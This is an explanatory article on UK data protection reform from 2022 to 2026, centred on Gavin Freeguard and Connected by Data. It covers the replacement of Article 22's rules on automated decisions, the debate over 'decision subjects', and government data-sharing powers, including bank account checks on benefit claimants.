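# Gavin Freeguard on UK data protection reform and safeguards for automated decisions

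## Gavin Freeguard, Connected by Data and the two data bills

Gavin Freeguard is a freelance consultant in the UK who works on data policy and digital government. From 2023 to 2025 he commented on two successive bills to rewrite the country's data protection law, mainly through Connected by Data, a campaign group where he is a policy associate. A Conservative government introduced the first, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), in July 2022, but it did not pass before the 2024 general election. Labour introduced the second, the Data (Use and Access) Bill (DUA Bill), in October 2024, and it became an Act in June 2025.

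Both bills amended the UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which stayed in law after Brexit and governs how organisations may use personal data. It gives rights to the "data subject", the identifiable living person whose data an organisation processes. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforced it while Parliament debated the bills. Among other changes, each bill rewrote Article 22, which restricts organisations from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone.

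### Freeguard and Connected by Data

Freeguard worked full time from 2013 to 2020 at the Institute for Government, a think tank that works to make government more effective, and was programme director by the time he left. He led its work on digital government and data, including Whitehall Monitor, a project that draws heavily on the government's own open data. He continued to run its Data Bites events as an associate until March 2024. Earlier, he had helped run the Orwell Prize for political writing and had advised Harriet Harman, then in Labour's shadow cabinet, on culture, media and sport. His job with Harman is relevant because he later commented on a Conservative bill and then a Labour one.

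As a freelancer, he has had several clients at once. He joined the Open Data Institute as a special adviser in February 2021, according to the ODI's *Gavin Freeguard* profile, and from November 2022 he looked after its policy team while it sought a new head. He has also worked for mySociety, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the fact-checkers Full Fact. These organisations and Connected by Data take their own positions on data and technology policy, which are not evidence of his. His role at Connected by Data was closer to a convenor's than a spokesman's. MyData's *Gavin Freeguard*, a conference biography from 2023, describes it as helping to coordinate civil society activity on the DPDI Bill.

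Jeni Tennison founded Connected by Data, a non-profit company, in 2022 with money from the Shuttleworth Foundation. Its stated aim is for communities to have "a powerful say in decisions about data and AI". In summer 2022 the foundation announced that it would close, and Tennison (2022), in *Weeknotes*, called the loss of a possible third year's funding "disappointing but not fatal". The group has stayed small, and its *Annual Report 2024–25* puts its income for the year at about £446,000.

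Data protection law works mostly through individuals, who consent, ask for copies of their files or complain. Connected by Data wants strong individual rights, but it also wants people to have collective representation and a democratic say over how organisations govern data. In its first response to the DPDI Bill, a staff note published days after the bill, Connected by Data (2022) complained that the bill gave too little weight to the public's voice and to the effects of data use on whole groups of people.

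To press the case, the group brought together the Data and AI Civil Society Network, which has over 100 participants, including trade unions, digital rights groups such as Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, the consumer organisation Which?, the NSPCC and the Church of England. Members shared intelligence and worked together on briefings for MPs and peers. In its annual report, Connected by Data credits the network's campaigning with helping to prevent the DPDI Bill from becoming law. That seems generous, because the bill had already passed the Commons and failed when a general election came before the Lords had finished with it. Opposition may have slowed the bill and so left it more exposed to an early election, but no one has shown that it would have failed without one.

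### The Data Policy Digest and other commentary

Freeguard's main outlet was the newsletter *Data Policy Digest*. Up to twice a month, it rounded up what government, Parliament, companies and campaigners had been doing on data and AI, with a focus on the UK. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust helped to pay for it. By the end it had 740 subscribers, a modest number, though it was meant for people who already worked on data policy.

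Most of each edition of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* consists of links. A typical paragraph lists a dozen headlines, each followed by the publisher's name in brackets, and Freeguard seldom says whether he agrees with them. His judgements come in asides, often jokes. Welcoming readers to 2024 in the eleventh edition (2024), he promised a much quieter year, immediately took it back, and listed "the odd controversial bit of data-related legislation" among what was to come. Readers can learn from this that the bill was contentious and that Freeguard found the workload funny, but not which side he took.

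Opinions in the first few editions, from spring 2023, are safer to attribute to Connected by Data than to Freeguard. Those editions gave a colleague's email address for feedback, and the first mostly uses "we". Freeguard's own address appears from the fifth edition.

Freeguard live-tweeted the Lords' first debate on the DPDI Bill in December 2023, and Connected by Data published summaries of that debate and of the bill's last day in the Commons. During what the group called the bill's "erratic legislative journey", he also chaired an open online meeting for anyone who wanted to share first reactions, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* resource page. The meeting was confidential, so there is no public record of what he said there.

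### The passage of the two bills

The first bill developed slowly. Ministers hinted at data legislation in the National Data Strategy of September 2020 and opened a consultation, *Data: A New Direction*, in September 2021. The Queen's Speech of May 2022 included a Data Reform Bill, the government responded to the consultation in June, and the DPDI Bill reached Parliament in July. MPs were due to debate it that September, but the Conservatives changed prime minister twice. The first edition of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, from April 2023, recounts this history and mentions a nickname for the bill, the "Data Protraction Bill". Ministers had reintroduced the text as the "No. 2" Bill on 8 March 2023, and the newsletter concluded that "very little has really changed".

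After that the bill moved faster. Twenty MPs spoke at second reading, the debate on a bill's principles, on 17 April 2023. A committee of ten Conservatives, six Labour members and one SNP member then examined the bill line by line, according to the second edition of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). Tennison was among the witnesses on the committee's first day, 10 May. The bill cleared the Commons on 29 November, after ministers had added a large batch of late amendments. It had its second reading in the Lords on 19 December and reached committee stage there in spring 2024. The bill had still not passed when Parliament closed on 24 May ahead of the July election, according to the law firm RPC's *New Data (Use and Access) Bill*.

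Labour introduced its replacement bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024. Five days later Freeguard gave his first reaction in the 26th edition of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2024). He complained that the bill had not appeared in any list of forthcoming business ("totally normal country, etc") and that the full text came out some hours after the formal introduction. Going through the bill part by part, he noted that Labour had dropped the plans to do away with data protection officers and abolish the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. It had kept the plans for digital identity services, a register of underground pipes and cables, and schemes for sharing customer data between companies. It had also added access to social media data for researchers.

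Freeguard came close to a verdict in that edition. He listed areas that had "caused controversy last time round" and put two in brackets, automated decision making and recognised legitimate interests, with the comment "would reduce safeguards". Recognised legitimate interests are purposes listed in law for which an organisation may use personal data without weighing its interest against the individual's. It is unclear whether his comment applied to both changes or only the second, but he was writing in his own voice and presented the loss of protection as a fact about the bill.

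Elsewhere in the piece, he expected there would "still be concerns" about automated decisions, legitimate interests, scientific research and ministers' use of secondary legislation, but he did not say that he shared them. He thought the plan to replace the ICO with an Information Commission "not hugely controversial" and the new duties on the regulator "a bit more controversial". According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *UK data reform resurrected* (2024), these duties include having regard to innovation and competition, and also to children's lower awareness of the risks, a duty the DPDI Bill had left out. Freeguard referred readers to reactions from the ICO, the trade body techUK, the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Open Data Institute and two unhappy campaign groups, Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, among others.

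Funding for Freeguard's regular coverage ran out partway through the DUA Bill's passage. Peers held the second reading on 19 November and began committee stage on 3 December, according to UK Parliament's *Lords tidies up Data Use and Access Bill*. The report stage, at which the whole House of Lords votes on amendments, started on 21 January 2025, according to Wilkins (2025), in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*. That month, Freeguard told subscribers that the 28th edition would be the last in its existing form because the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust had turned down the latest application. A slimmed-down 29th edition later covered mostly Parliament and government. His regular coverage of the bill is therefore much fuller for its first three months than for the period in which it became law.

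The bill had its third reading in the Lords on 5 February 2025, as shown in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). The two Houses then disagreed over copyright. Peers wanted AI companies to disclose which protected works they had used in training, and the law firm BCLP's *Getting the balance right* describes how the dispute delayed the whole bill. Automated decisions and data subjects' rights did not cause the delay. Connected by Data concluded in its annual report that campaigners need "strong retail-politics hooks" to influence a bill like this one, particularly in the Commons.

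The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, but ministers brought it into force in stages. Most of the data protection provisions started on 5 February 2026, according to the government's commencement guidance, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, and the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). The ICO's statement also gives 19 June 2026 as the start date for the duty on organisations to have a complaints procedure. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS, the department responsible, announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

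### The economic case and EU adequacy

Conservative and Labour ministers both argued that reform would support growth. In the Commons in April 2023, the Conservatives promised "simpler, easier, clearer regulation" that would help businesses and free them to innovate. Labour, then in opposition, replied that the DPDI Bill would make the rules more complex and weaken protections. Once in government, Labour said its own bill would be worth £10 billion over ten years, as reported in Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers*. Freeguard linked to the press release with that figure in its headline and remarked on its odd embargo, but did not comment on the figure.

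It is unclear how much of the £10 billion relates to data protection. When Baroness Jones, the minister, opened the Lords debate in November 2024, she said the bill's first three parts were the ones "focused on growing the economy", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *House of Lords debates the UK's new Data Bill*. Those parts cover data-sharing schemes for customers, digital identity and the underground register, while the changes to the UK GDPR are in Part 5. She also said that the data economy made up an estimated 6.9% of GDP and that data-enabled services exports were worth £259 billion, but these figures measure the sector's size rather than what the bill would add to it. On this reading, a critic could have accepted most of the growth case and still opposed the new rules on automated decisions.

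Connected by Data disputed the savings in its briefings on the DPDI Bill. It argued that most small and medium-sized firms were already exempt from the costliest parts of the GDPR, and that the largest companies would save almost nothing because they would have to support a new British regime alongside the others they already dealt with. It also argued that damage to public trust would make people warier of sharing data and adopting technology, which would reduce the gains. It called the economic benefits "marginal and unproven". The point about large companies is the strongest of these, because a firm that also operates in the EU must meet EU rules there regardless of UK law. It applies less to a purely domestic business, and the trust argument is a prediction that would be hard to test.

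The group also worried that the UK could lose EU adequacy, the European Commission's finding that UK law protects data well enough for it to flow freely from the EU. Without that finding, companies would have to pay for other legal safeguards to transfer data to the UK. Connected by Data warned that the DPDI Bill risked "a politicised decision" at a time of strained relations with the EU. Labour, then in opposition, gave the same warning.

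The drafters of the DUA Bill seem to have taken the danger seriously. Clifford Chance found that many provisions were substantially the same as before, but that Labour had dropped an attempt to narrow the definition of personal data and several proposals to lighten compliance, apparently mostly to protect adequacy. Wilkins adds that Labour also dropped plans to remove record-keeping duties and impact assessments. However, the bill would let a minister approve transfers of data to a third country if protection there was "not materially lower" than in the UK, which Clifford Chance thought might depart from the EU's test of "essential equivalence".

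In June 2025 the Commission extended its 2021 decisions on the UK by six months so that it could examine the law as amended by the DUA Act. It renewed them on 19 December 2025, finding that UK safeguards were still essentially equivalent to the EU's (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). The feared loss did not happen, but this does not prove the earlier warning wrong, since the Commission never had to rule on the DPDI Bill, which went further. The renewed decisions run until 27 December 2031, and the Commission will review how they are working after four years.

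## How the bills changed the rules on automated decisions

Labour kept most of the Conservatives' plan to replace Article 22. The plan was clause 11 of the first DPDI Bill in 2022 and of the No. 2 Bill in 2023. It was then clause 80 of the DUA Bill, and became section 80 of the DUA Act. Each version replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. An organisation used to need one of three justifications before it let a computer alone make a significant decision about someone. Now it can usually do so as long as the person can find out about the decision and challenge it.

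### The old Article 22

The old article, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, gave a data subject the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision had a legal effect or a similarly significant one. The new articles keep this test of significance. According to the ICO's draft guidance on them, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), refusing someone a visa or a benefit has a legal effect, turning down an online credit application has a similarly significant effect, and a video service's recommendations usually have neither.

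The article did not define "solely", so the ICO defined it in guidance. A decision still counted as solely automated if a person only typed in the data or applied whatever the machine produced. It fell outside the article only if someone weighed the result before it took effect and had real discretion to change it, as four lawyers from Latham & Watkins explain in Privacy Laws & Business (2025).

Three exceptions allowed an organisation to fully automate a decision: if this was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law required or authorised it and laid down suitable safeguards, or if the person had given explicit consent. The rules were stricter for special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. Although an exception removed the normal requirement for human involvement, the person could still give their own point of view, contest the outcome and ask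 for a human to intervene.

### Articles 22A to 22D

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the ICO's old reading into law. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. In January 2025, the Latham & Watkins lawyers could not tell what this requirement would mean in practice. The ICO has since said the requirement exists because profiling is often too complex for a human reviewer to explain or challenge properly.

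Article 22B still bars organisations from taking a significant, solely automated decision based even partly on special category data unless one of two conditions applies. The first is that the decision is based entirely on data the person has explicitly consented to them using. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bans significant, solely automated decisions that rely on recognised legitimate interests, which are listed purposes that need no balancing test.

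Organisations can now automate all other significant decisions on any other lawful basis. For instance, a lender that scores loan applications automatically previously had to fit within one of the three exceptions. It can now rely on its ordinary legitimate interests, though it must still weigh them against the applicant's.

In return, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decisions it has taken and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Police forces have parallel rules that cover only adverse decisions. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

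Article 22D lets ministers adjust these rules by regulations, which Parliament must approve. Ministers can decide what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects are "similarly significant". They can also add safeguards, set detailed requirements for the existing ones, or rule that a particular measure does not satisfy them.

The DPDI and DUA versions share this structure but differ in places. The DPDI Bill would have lowered the threshold for refusing requests, including those about automated decisions, by letting organisations refuse any that were "vexatious or excessive". Open Rights Group's *Briefing* for the Lords second reading welcomed Labour's decision to drop this change, but objected that ministers would be able to remove safeguards as well as add them. In the *Data Use and Access Act 2025* as passed, regulations about safeguards "may not amend Article 22C", so ministers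 cannot remove the four basic safeguards unless Parliament legislates again. However, a minister could still reduce the number of people these safeguards protect. If regulations treated a quick human check as meaningful involvement, decisions checked this way would no longer be solely automated, so the safeguards would not apply.

### Data subjects and decision subjects

Connected by Data's main objection applied to both the old article and the new ones. They give rights to the data subject, but an automated decision can affect people without using their data. In a September 2022 briefing signed by Tennison, Connected by Data argued that the first DPDI Bill "confuses who a decision affects with the source of the data".

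In her written evidence to MPs, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill*, Tennison (2023) described two ways this happens. Organisations train a model on one set of people and apply it to another, as when the exams regulator Ofqual used past results to grade students during the pandemic. They also use personal data to make decisions about whole groups, such as where to send gritting lorries or police patrols. She wanted the law to protect "decision subjects", which she defined as "living individuals for whom a decision is a significant decision". She took the term from scholars such as Reuben Binns at Oxford.

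Her amendments would have replaced "data subject" with "decision subject" throughout clause 11 of the DPDI (No. 2) Bill. They would also have applied the restriction and the safeguards to decisions based on somebody else's personal data. She accepted that equality, human rights and consumer law already protect many of the interests at stake. But in her view, people had no right to be told about an automated decision or to challenge it unless it used their own data.

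#### A recruiter that predicts sickness absence

In one of Tennison's examples, a profiling company collects mental health data from volunteers and uses it to build a model that predicts mental health conditions from social media feeds. It uses each prediction to estimate how much time a person will take off work. A recruitment agency then uses the model to reject candidates likely to be absent for long periods.

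The candidates are data subjects because the model reads their feeds. Automated rejection is a significant decision. Under the old Article 22, the agency would have needed explicit consent, legal authority or contractual necessity, and it would have struggled to show that reading people's social media was necessary for a contract. Under the new articles, it would need none of these unless special category data was involved. It could rely on its legitimate interests, if they outweighed the candidates' interests, and offer the four safeguards. It would then be up to a rejected candidate to contest the decision.

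Much therefore depends on whether a predicted health condition is special category data. Tennison treated the agency as using no such data about the candidates. That looks doubtful, because the category includes data concerning health, and a record that a named candidate probably has depression concerns that person's health whether it came from a doctor or a model. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the ICO tells organisations to work out whether the inferences they use involve special category data, so the regulator evidently accepts that some do.

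The agency would have a better argument if it received only a figure for expected days of absence. But that figure still comes from a health prediction, and Article 22B covers decisions based even "partly" on processing special category data. The hardest case is a model that predicts absence directly from the candidate's posts, without first predicting a diagnosis, because the agency could then plausibly say that it never processed health data about the candidate.

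If the inference counts, the new law protects the candidate about as well as the old one did. If it does not, the candidate has lost a protection that Tennison's amendment would have restored. Her version of Article 22B covered special category data "whether relating to the decision subject or otherwise", which would have included the volunteers' mental health records.

#### A price for an anonymous shopper

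In Tennison's other example, an online shopper has blocked tracking cookies and does not share their location. The seller knows from data on the buying patterns of "similarly anonymous users" that such people will pay more. It automatically quotes a higher price without using any personal data about the shopper.

The result here is the same under the old and new laws. If the seller cannot identify the shopper, there is no data subject, so neither the old right nor the new safeguards apply. The price would also have to affect the shopper significantly. The ICO lists dynamic pricing among the practices that may have a significant effect on people's choices, but a small surcharge on a one-off purchase probably would not qualify.

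The shopper is a better example of the gap than the recruiter, because the shopper has no rights over the decision, however sensitive or costly it is. The example also shows a weakness in the proposed amendments, because Tennison's version of Article 22C would still have covered only decisions based on personal data about someone. If the earlier customers were anonymous, the seller's records about them were not personal data either, and the shopper would have remained unprotected. To protect the shopper in that case, Parliament would have had to regulate automated decisions whatever data they used, which goes well beyond data protection law.

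### The committee debate of 16 May 2023

MPs debated the argument two days after the date on Tennison's evidence. Labour's Stephanie Peacock proposed adding a clause defining decision subjects to the DPDI (No. 2) Bill, along with more than two dozen linked amendments. She used both examples in her speech, recorded in Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*. She said the rejected job candidate would not have the same safeguards as a data subject. That overstated the problem, because a candidate whose feed the model has processed is also a data subject.

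The minister, Sir John Whittingdale, said the government also wanted to protect everyone affected but did not accept the distinction between data subjects and decision subjects. He argued that decision subjects were already "a sub-group of data subjects", because identifying someone to make a decision about them made them a data subject. This argument works well for the recruiter example but poorly for the anonymous shopper, or for residents of a road that the council decides not to grit, because they can be affected without being identified.

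Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, asked about "lookalike" advertising, in which a platform finds people who resemble a company's existing customers. Whittingdale replied that anyone affected by a decision based on another person's characteristics was within the broader definition of a data subject. When Labour's Chi Onwurah asked whether a decision subject could ever fall outside that definition, he again said no, but this time he described people affected by decisions based on data "about individuals themselves". He added that if such a situation did arise, "obviously it will need to be considered". Connected by Data would have got most of what it wanted under the first reply, but nothing in the bill supported that reply, and the second went back to the ordinary definition.

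Peacock pressed her amendment to a vote, but the committee had a Conservative majority, so she could not win without government support. Carol Monaghan of the SNP, who also cited Connected by Data, had an amendment requiring organisations to notify people of every significant solely automated decision. Whittingdale said that Article 22C already ensured this, and Monaghan chose not to move her amendment, though Hansard records that she might bring it back later.

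Labour also wanted ministers to publish an impact assessment, and the Information Commissioner to give a view on it, before the safeguards could be changed by regulation. Whittingdale thought parliamentary approval was enough. He rejected another amendment that would have guaranteed statutory ICO guidance on terms such as "meaningful human involvement", because he thought non-statutory guidance would be easier to update.

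In the tenth edition of the *Data Policy Digest*, published by Connected by Data in December 2023, Freeguard reported that all non-government amendments at the Commons report stage had failed, including those on automated decisions. He did not say there whether he supported them. The DUA Act gives the rights in Article 22C only to data subjects.

### The arguments over clause 80 of the DUA Bill

Freeguard's phrase "would reduce safeguards" fairly describes clause 80, whether or not he had it in mind. In most cases, people lost the right not to face a solely automated decision, though they kept the right to challenge one.

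Ministers emphasised clarity, with Baroness Jones telling the Lords that the new articles set out the existing safeguards "much more clearly". According to Open Rights Group, which attended a ministerial roundtable, the government also wanted to encourage wider adoption of AI. The Latham & Watkins lawyers suggested that the changes might benefit employers screening applications or calculating bonuses, for example, and lenders processing loans faster. The Information Commissioner said that the clause "strikes a good balance" between the benefits of automation and extra protection for special category data. His support carries some weight because in 2021 the ICO had instead recommended extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions.

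Public Law Project, a legal charity, accepted that automation can make decisions quicker, cheaper and more consistent. But in evidence to MPs on the DUA Bill, it disputed that safeguards should depend on whether a decision uses special category data. Other data can act as a proxy for sensitive characteristics, and some harmful systems never used sensitive data at all. It cited the 2020 A-level algorithm, which downgraded disadvantaged students, and the Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI, which used records such as water bills and led officials to visit the homes of innocent migrants. This seems to me the most persuasive criticism of clause 80, since the effect on a person does not depend on the legal category of the data.

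Public Law Project also thought that ministers were misdescribing the change. Baroness Jones had told peers that clause 80 was meant to ensure that "people's futures are not being decided by an automated machine". The charity pointed out that the clause permits this whenever no special category data is involved. The text supports the charity, because the definition of meaningful human involvement determines when the safeguards apply but does not require a human to take part.

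Public Law Project also found the safeguards vague. Article 22C does not specify when an organisation must notify someone, or require it to explain how it reached the decision in that person's case. Public Law Project feared that organisations would publish generic information in an obscure privacy notice, leaving people with too little information to challenge a decision. It also wanted the bill to specify that a human reviewer must have the competence, training and authority to change the outcome. Baroness Jones had proposed the same wording for the DPDI Bill when she was in opposition, but the DUA Act does not include it.

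Open Rights Group argued that clause 80 would leave it to individuals to scrutinise and contest decisions made by systems outside their control. The government had replied that people could still use their general right to object to data processing, but an organisation can override that objection if its grounds are strong enough. The group weakened its case slightly by calling the old Article 22 right "unconditional" after listing its exceptions earlier in the same briefing. Its comparison still holds for anyone whose case fell outside those exceptions.

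### The rules in 2026

On 31 March 2026, less than two months after the new articles took full effect, the ICO began consulting on draft guidance. It described the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The consultation closed on 29 May.

The draft sets a fairly demanding standard for meaningful human involvement. The ICO expects a reviewer to understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result, which is close to what Public Law Project wanted in the Act. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system does not count, and neither does spot-checking, because it leaves some decisions unreviewed. If an organisation cannot reliably tell which people a decision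 will affect significantly, it should apply the safeguards to all of them. But the ICO also says the rules cover only decisions that involve some evaluation of personal information, so they do not cover Tennison's anonymous shopper.

These tests may matter a great deal in recruitment. ICO research published alongside the draft found that many employers using automated hiring tools were probably making solely automated decisions without adequately telling candidates, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Several did not realise, or did not acknowledge, that they were doing so. Such employers are unlikely to be offering the safeguards that Article 22C requires.

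The final guidance is due in winter 2026, according to ICO's *Technology* page, and on 13 November the regulator still called it forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) notes that the government promised the code while the DUA Bill was going through Parliament. Regulations requiring the code came into force on 12 May 2026. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, so it will have more force than the non-statutory guidance Whittingdale preferred in 2023. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

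## Data sharing by public bodies and government access to personal data

In summer 2022, Freeguard, an associate of the Institute for Government, and Paul Shepley, a data scientist there, studied how public bodies had shared personal data during the Covid-19 pandemic. In their published research, they concluded that the law had mostly not been the obstacle to sharing, and advised ministers to reconsider parts of the DPDI Bill. The Conservatives and then Labour nevertheless pressed ahead with new ways for the state to obtain personal data, including a power to make banks check the accounts of people on benefits.

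### What worked in the pandemic

*Data sharing during coronavirus* (Freeguard and Shepley, February 2023) draws on six private roundtables, interviews and desk research. The roundtables covered legislation, counter-fraud work, the flow of data between national and local government, the NHS Covid-19 Data Store, the GPDPR scheme for sharing GP records, and the service that got food and medicine to people who were shielding. Most participants had worked on these projects or similar ones, and they spoke anonymously unless they chose otherwise. The findings are therefore insiders' accounts of what helped and hindered them, and nobody counted how often each obstacle came up.

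The shielding service was one of the successes. Its team knew exactly what the data was for, so they knew they needed people's addresses but not their medical conditions. The clear purpose also gave the project's leaders the confidence to turn down other requests for the data. Lawyers, technical staff and data protection specialists worked together on the service from the start.

Councils had a harder time getting data. Directors of public health had to explain repeatedly why they needed to know where infections were rising and vaccination rates were low. Ministers had set up NHS Test and Trace outside the public health system without planning how it would pass information to local authorities. Wales was better prepared because its public bodies had spent years agreeing common principles for sharing personal information.

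GPDPR ran into public opposition after the government consulted too little. The share of patients in England who had opted out of wider use of their records rose from 2.7% to 5.4%, so researchers could use the records of about 1.5 million fewer people. Officials had to pause the scheme.

Participants thought existing law gave officials a solid basis for sharing data while letting them act quickly. One said the Digital Economy Act 2017, which created powers to share data across the public sector, had cut the time needed to set up an agreement from 6–30 months to about four weeks at best. Many also praised impact assessments and data protection officers, requirements that the DPDI Bill would have removed. Freeguard and Shepley advised the government to keep both and to strengthen the bill's provisions on involving citizens. They also wanted officials to have a "playbook" with template agreements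 and links to guidance.

They did not treat sharing as good in itself. They wrote that "there are good reasons why data sharing should include some friction", and gave the 2020 exam-grading algorithm as an example of the harm personal data can do.

### Why officials did not use the powers they had

*Legislation to support data sharing*, Freeguard and Shepley's December 2022 write-up of the roundtable on legislation, gives the fullest account of the obstacles. It records what participants said, not the institute's view.

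Participants named three main barriers: some officials did not know which powers they had, some were afraid to use them, and organisations varied widely in their ability to handle data. Officials were afraid partly because the powers in the Digital Economy Act arrived at about the same time as the GDPR. The news was full of the fines that organisations might face, so officials concentrated on compliance. Early in the pandemic, too many asked for legal advice before they had worked out what data they wanted to share, with whom and why. A former senior government adviser made matters worse by telling a select committee that "we had to throw GDPR out" to respond to the pandemic. Participants thought this was wrong, since the law already allowed most of what the government needed.

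However, they did not think legislation was useless. Jessica McEvoy, a former deputy director at the Government Digital Service, said that "counter-intuitively, rules help you go faster". She recalled a team that had expected to move faster without a legal framework, but took 12 months to persuade another government organisation to share data.

### Recognised legitimate interests

Recognised legitimate interests are the broadest new route by which data can reach the state. For certain purposes, clause 70 of the DUA Bill removed the usual test that balances an organisation's interests against the individual's. These purposes include national security, defence, emergencies and crime, as Big Brother Watch (2025) told MPs in a briefing. They also include disclosing data to a public body that requests it for a public task.

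Suppose a council investigating illegal subletting asks a parcel company to identify who receives deliveries at certain flats. Previously, if the company relied on legitimate interests, it had to weigh the council's purpose against the residents' privacy, but it can now skip that step. It can still refuse, and it must still follow the other data protection rules, such as disclosing no more than necessary.

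The data protection training firm Amberhawk argued in evidence to MPs that this would let public bodies bypass safeguards. HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, can already demand personal data using powers that come with protections set by Parliament. If they instead ask for the same data and the company holding it agrees, those protections do not apply. Amberhawk called the new route "unrestricted", which is an overstatement because the company can refuse. But the people whose data it shares have no say in the decision.

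Ministers can add purposes to the list by regulations, which Parliament must approve. A new purpose must serve one of several public objectives, such as public health, taxation or the country's economic interests. Ministers must "have regard to" people's rights, but those rights do not override the minister's decision as they could under the balancing test. Big Brother Watch suggested that a future minister might list "workplace productivity", which would make it easier for employers to monitor staff. That is speculative, though the wording seems broad enough to allow it. Parliamentary approval may be a weak check, since MPs last rejected regulations of this kind in 1978, according to the group. Amberhawk noted that a Lords committee had found the power excessive.

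Connected by Data supported an amendment in the Lords to remove clause 70. Freeguard's own remark about reduced safeguards was much less specific.

The Conservatives had defended the idea by saying that some companies feared the legal consequences of getting the balance wrong. Baroness Jones, then in opposition, saw "no strong reason for needing that extra power", but as Labour's minister she later took a bill containing the same power through the Lords. Big Brother Watch argued that existing law already allowed almost everything on the list.

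The pandemic research gives the Conservative argument some support, because fear of data protection law did put people off sharing data. But it also suggests a reason to keep the balancing test. One participant valued impact assessments because they forced the team to consider whether an organisation's need for data outweighed the needs of individuals, which is very close to what the test requires. Better guidance and templates, as Freeguard and Shepley proposed, might have reduced the fear without removing the need to weigh the two.

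### Public services, health records and police time

The DUA Bill also made narrower changes. The Digital Economy Act let public bodies share data to improve services for individuals and households, and the bill extended this to services for businesses. The bill also allowed the government to impose information standards on IT suppliers in health care. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told MPs in February 2025 that patients were repeating tests and receiving the wrong medication because information did not move between systems. He also assured them that the bill did not change patient confidentiality (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*).

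The health measure addresses the problems found in the pandemic research better than recognised legitimate interests do. Freeguard and Shepley found that incompatible systems and poor-quality data had slowed projects, and that organisations often ignored the government's data standards until they needed to share something. Making suppliers follow common standards deals with part of that problem, but it will not correct bad records or improve officials' knowledge of their powers.

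The government claimed that the bill would save 140,000 hours of NHS staff time and 1.5 million hours of police time a year. The NHS in England employs about 1.5 million people, so its saving comes to less than six minutes per person. The police saving is roughly ten hours per officer in England and Wales, but it comes mainly from no longer requiring officers to log their reasons whenever they consult or disclose personal data. This saving may be worth having, but it is not evidence that the police needed new powers to share data.

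### Checks on benefit claimants' bank accounts

The DWP could already ask a bank for someone's transaction details if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, as Big Brother Watch (2024) explained to peers. But it could not make banks search customers' accounts for signs of fraud or error. The Conservatives added this power to the DPDI Bill in November 2023, days before MPs passed the bill by 269 votes to 31, according to City AM's *Bank spying powers to tackle benefit fraud inch closer to becoming law*. Banks would have had to run regular checks and report accounts that suggested a claimant might not be eligible.

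Ministers argued that the DWP lacked some information about claimants. It can check their earnings against HMRC data, but it relies on them to report their savings and time abroad. If they report these wrongly, they can build up debts and taxpayers lose money. DWP's *Factsheet* sets out this reasoning for Labour's later version of the power. The Conservative government had made a similar case for the earlier version in a May 2024 letter, DWP's *Data Protection Digital Information Bill* (2024), which presented the data as a way to find fraud and error "more proactively".

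#### The objections Freeguard recorded

In January 2024 Freeguard listed the bank powers among the late amendments that had angered peers. He also linked to coverage of a letter to The Times in which the Information Commissioner expressed concern, and to a petition against the powers. He did not give his own opinion of the powers.

Connected by Data published a fuller summary of the Lords debate. It has no byline, but Freeguard probably wrote it, since the writer mentions "my live tweeting". Baroness Young, a Labour peer, called the power a major intrusion into the privacy of almost everyone in the UK and a threat to confidentiality between banks and customers. Lord Vaux, a crossbencher, called it "draconian". Lord Bassam, for Labour, thought it covered 40% of the population and asked why ministers had not consulted anyone. Lord Sikka questioned the expected savings because the government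 had given conflicting numbers. Another Labour peer, Lord Davies, said the banks' trade body, UK Finance, wanted a narrower power that would not harm vulnerable customers.

Freeguard's earlier work touches on the subject but doesn't establish where he stood. *Data sharing for counter fraud activities* (Shepley and Freeguard, 2023) summarised a roundtable that included high street banks, but the roundtable took place more than a year before ministers added the power to the bill. Several years earlier, Freeguard's *Sharing and safeguarding data in government* reported a 2014 poll in which more than 70% of people thought tax and benefit records should be shared to catch fraud. Only 12% gave the government a high score for trust with their data. The question about sharing covered records the state already held, so the answer is weak evidence of support for searching bank accounts.

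#### The return of the power in 2025

Labour left the measure out of the DUA Bill but put a similar one in separate fraud legislation. The Information Commissioner linked the two measures in the ICO's *Eligibility verification measure in the Public Authorities Bill*, and said it was ultimately for the government to decide whether the measure was necessary, proportionate and fair. The bill became the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act in December 2025. The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025) brought the power into effect two months later.

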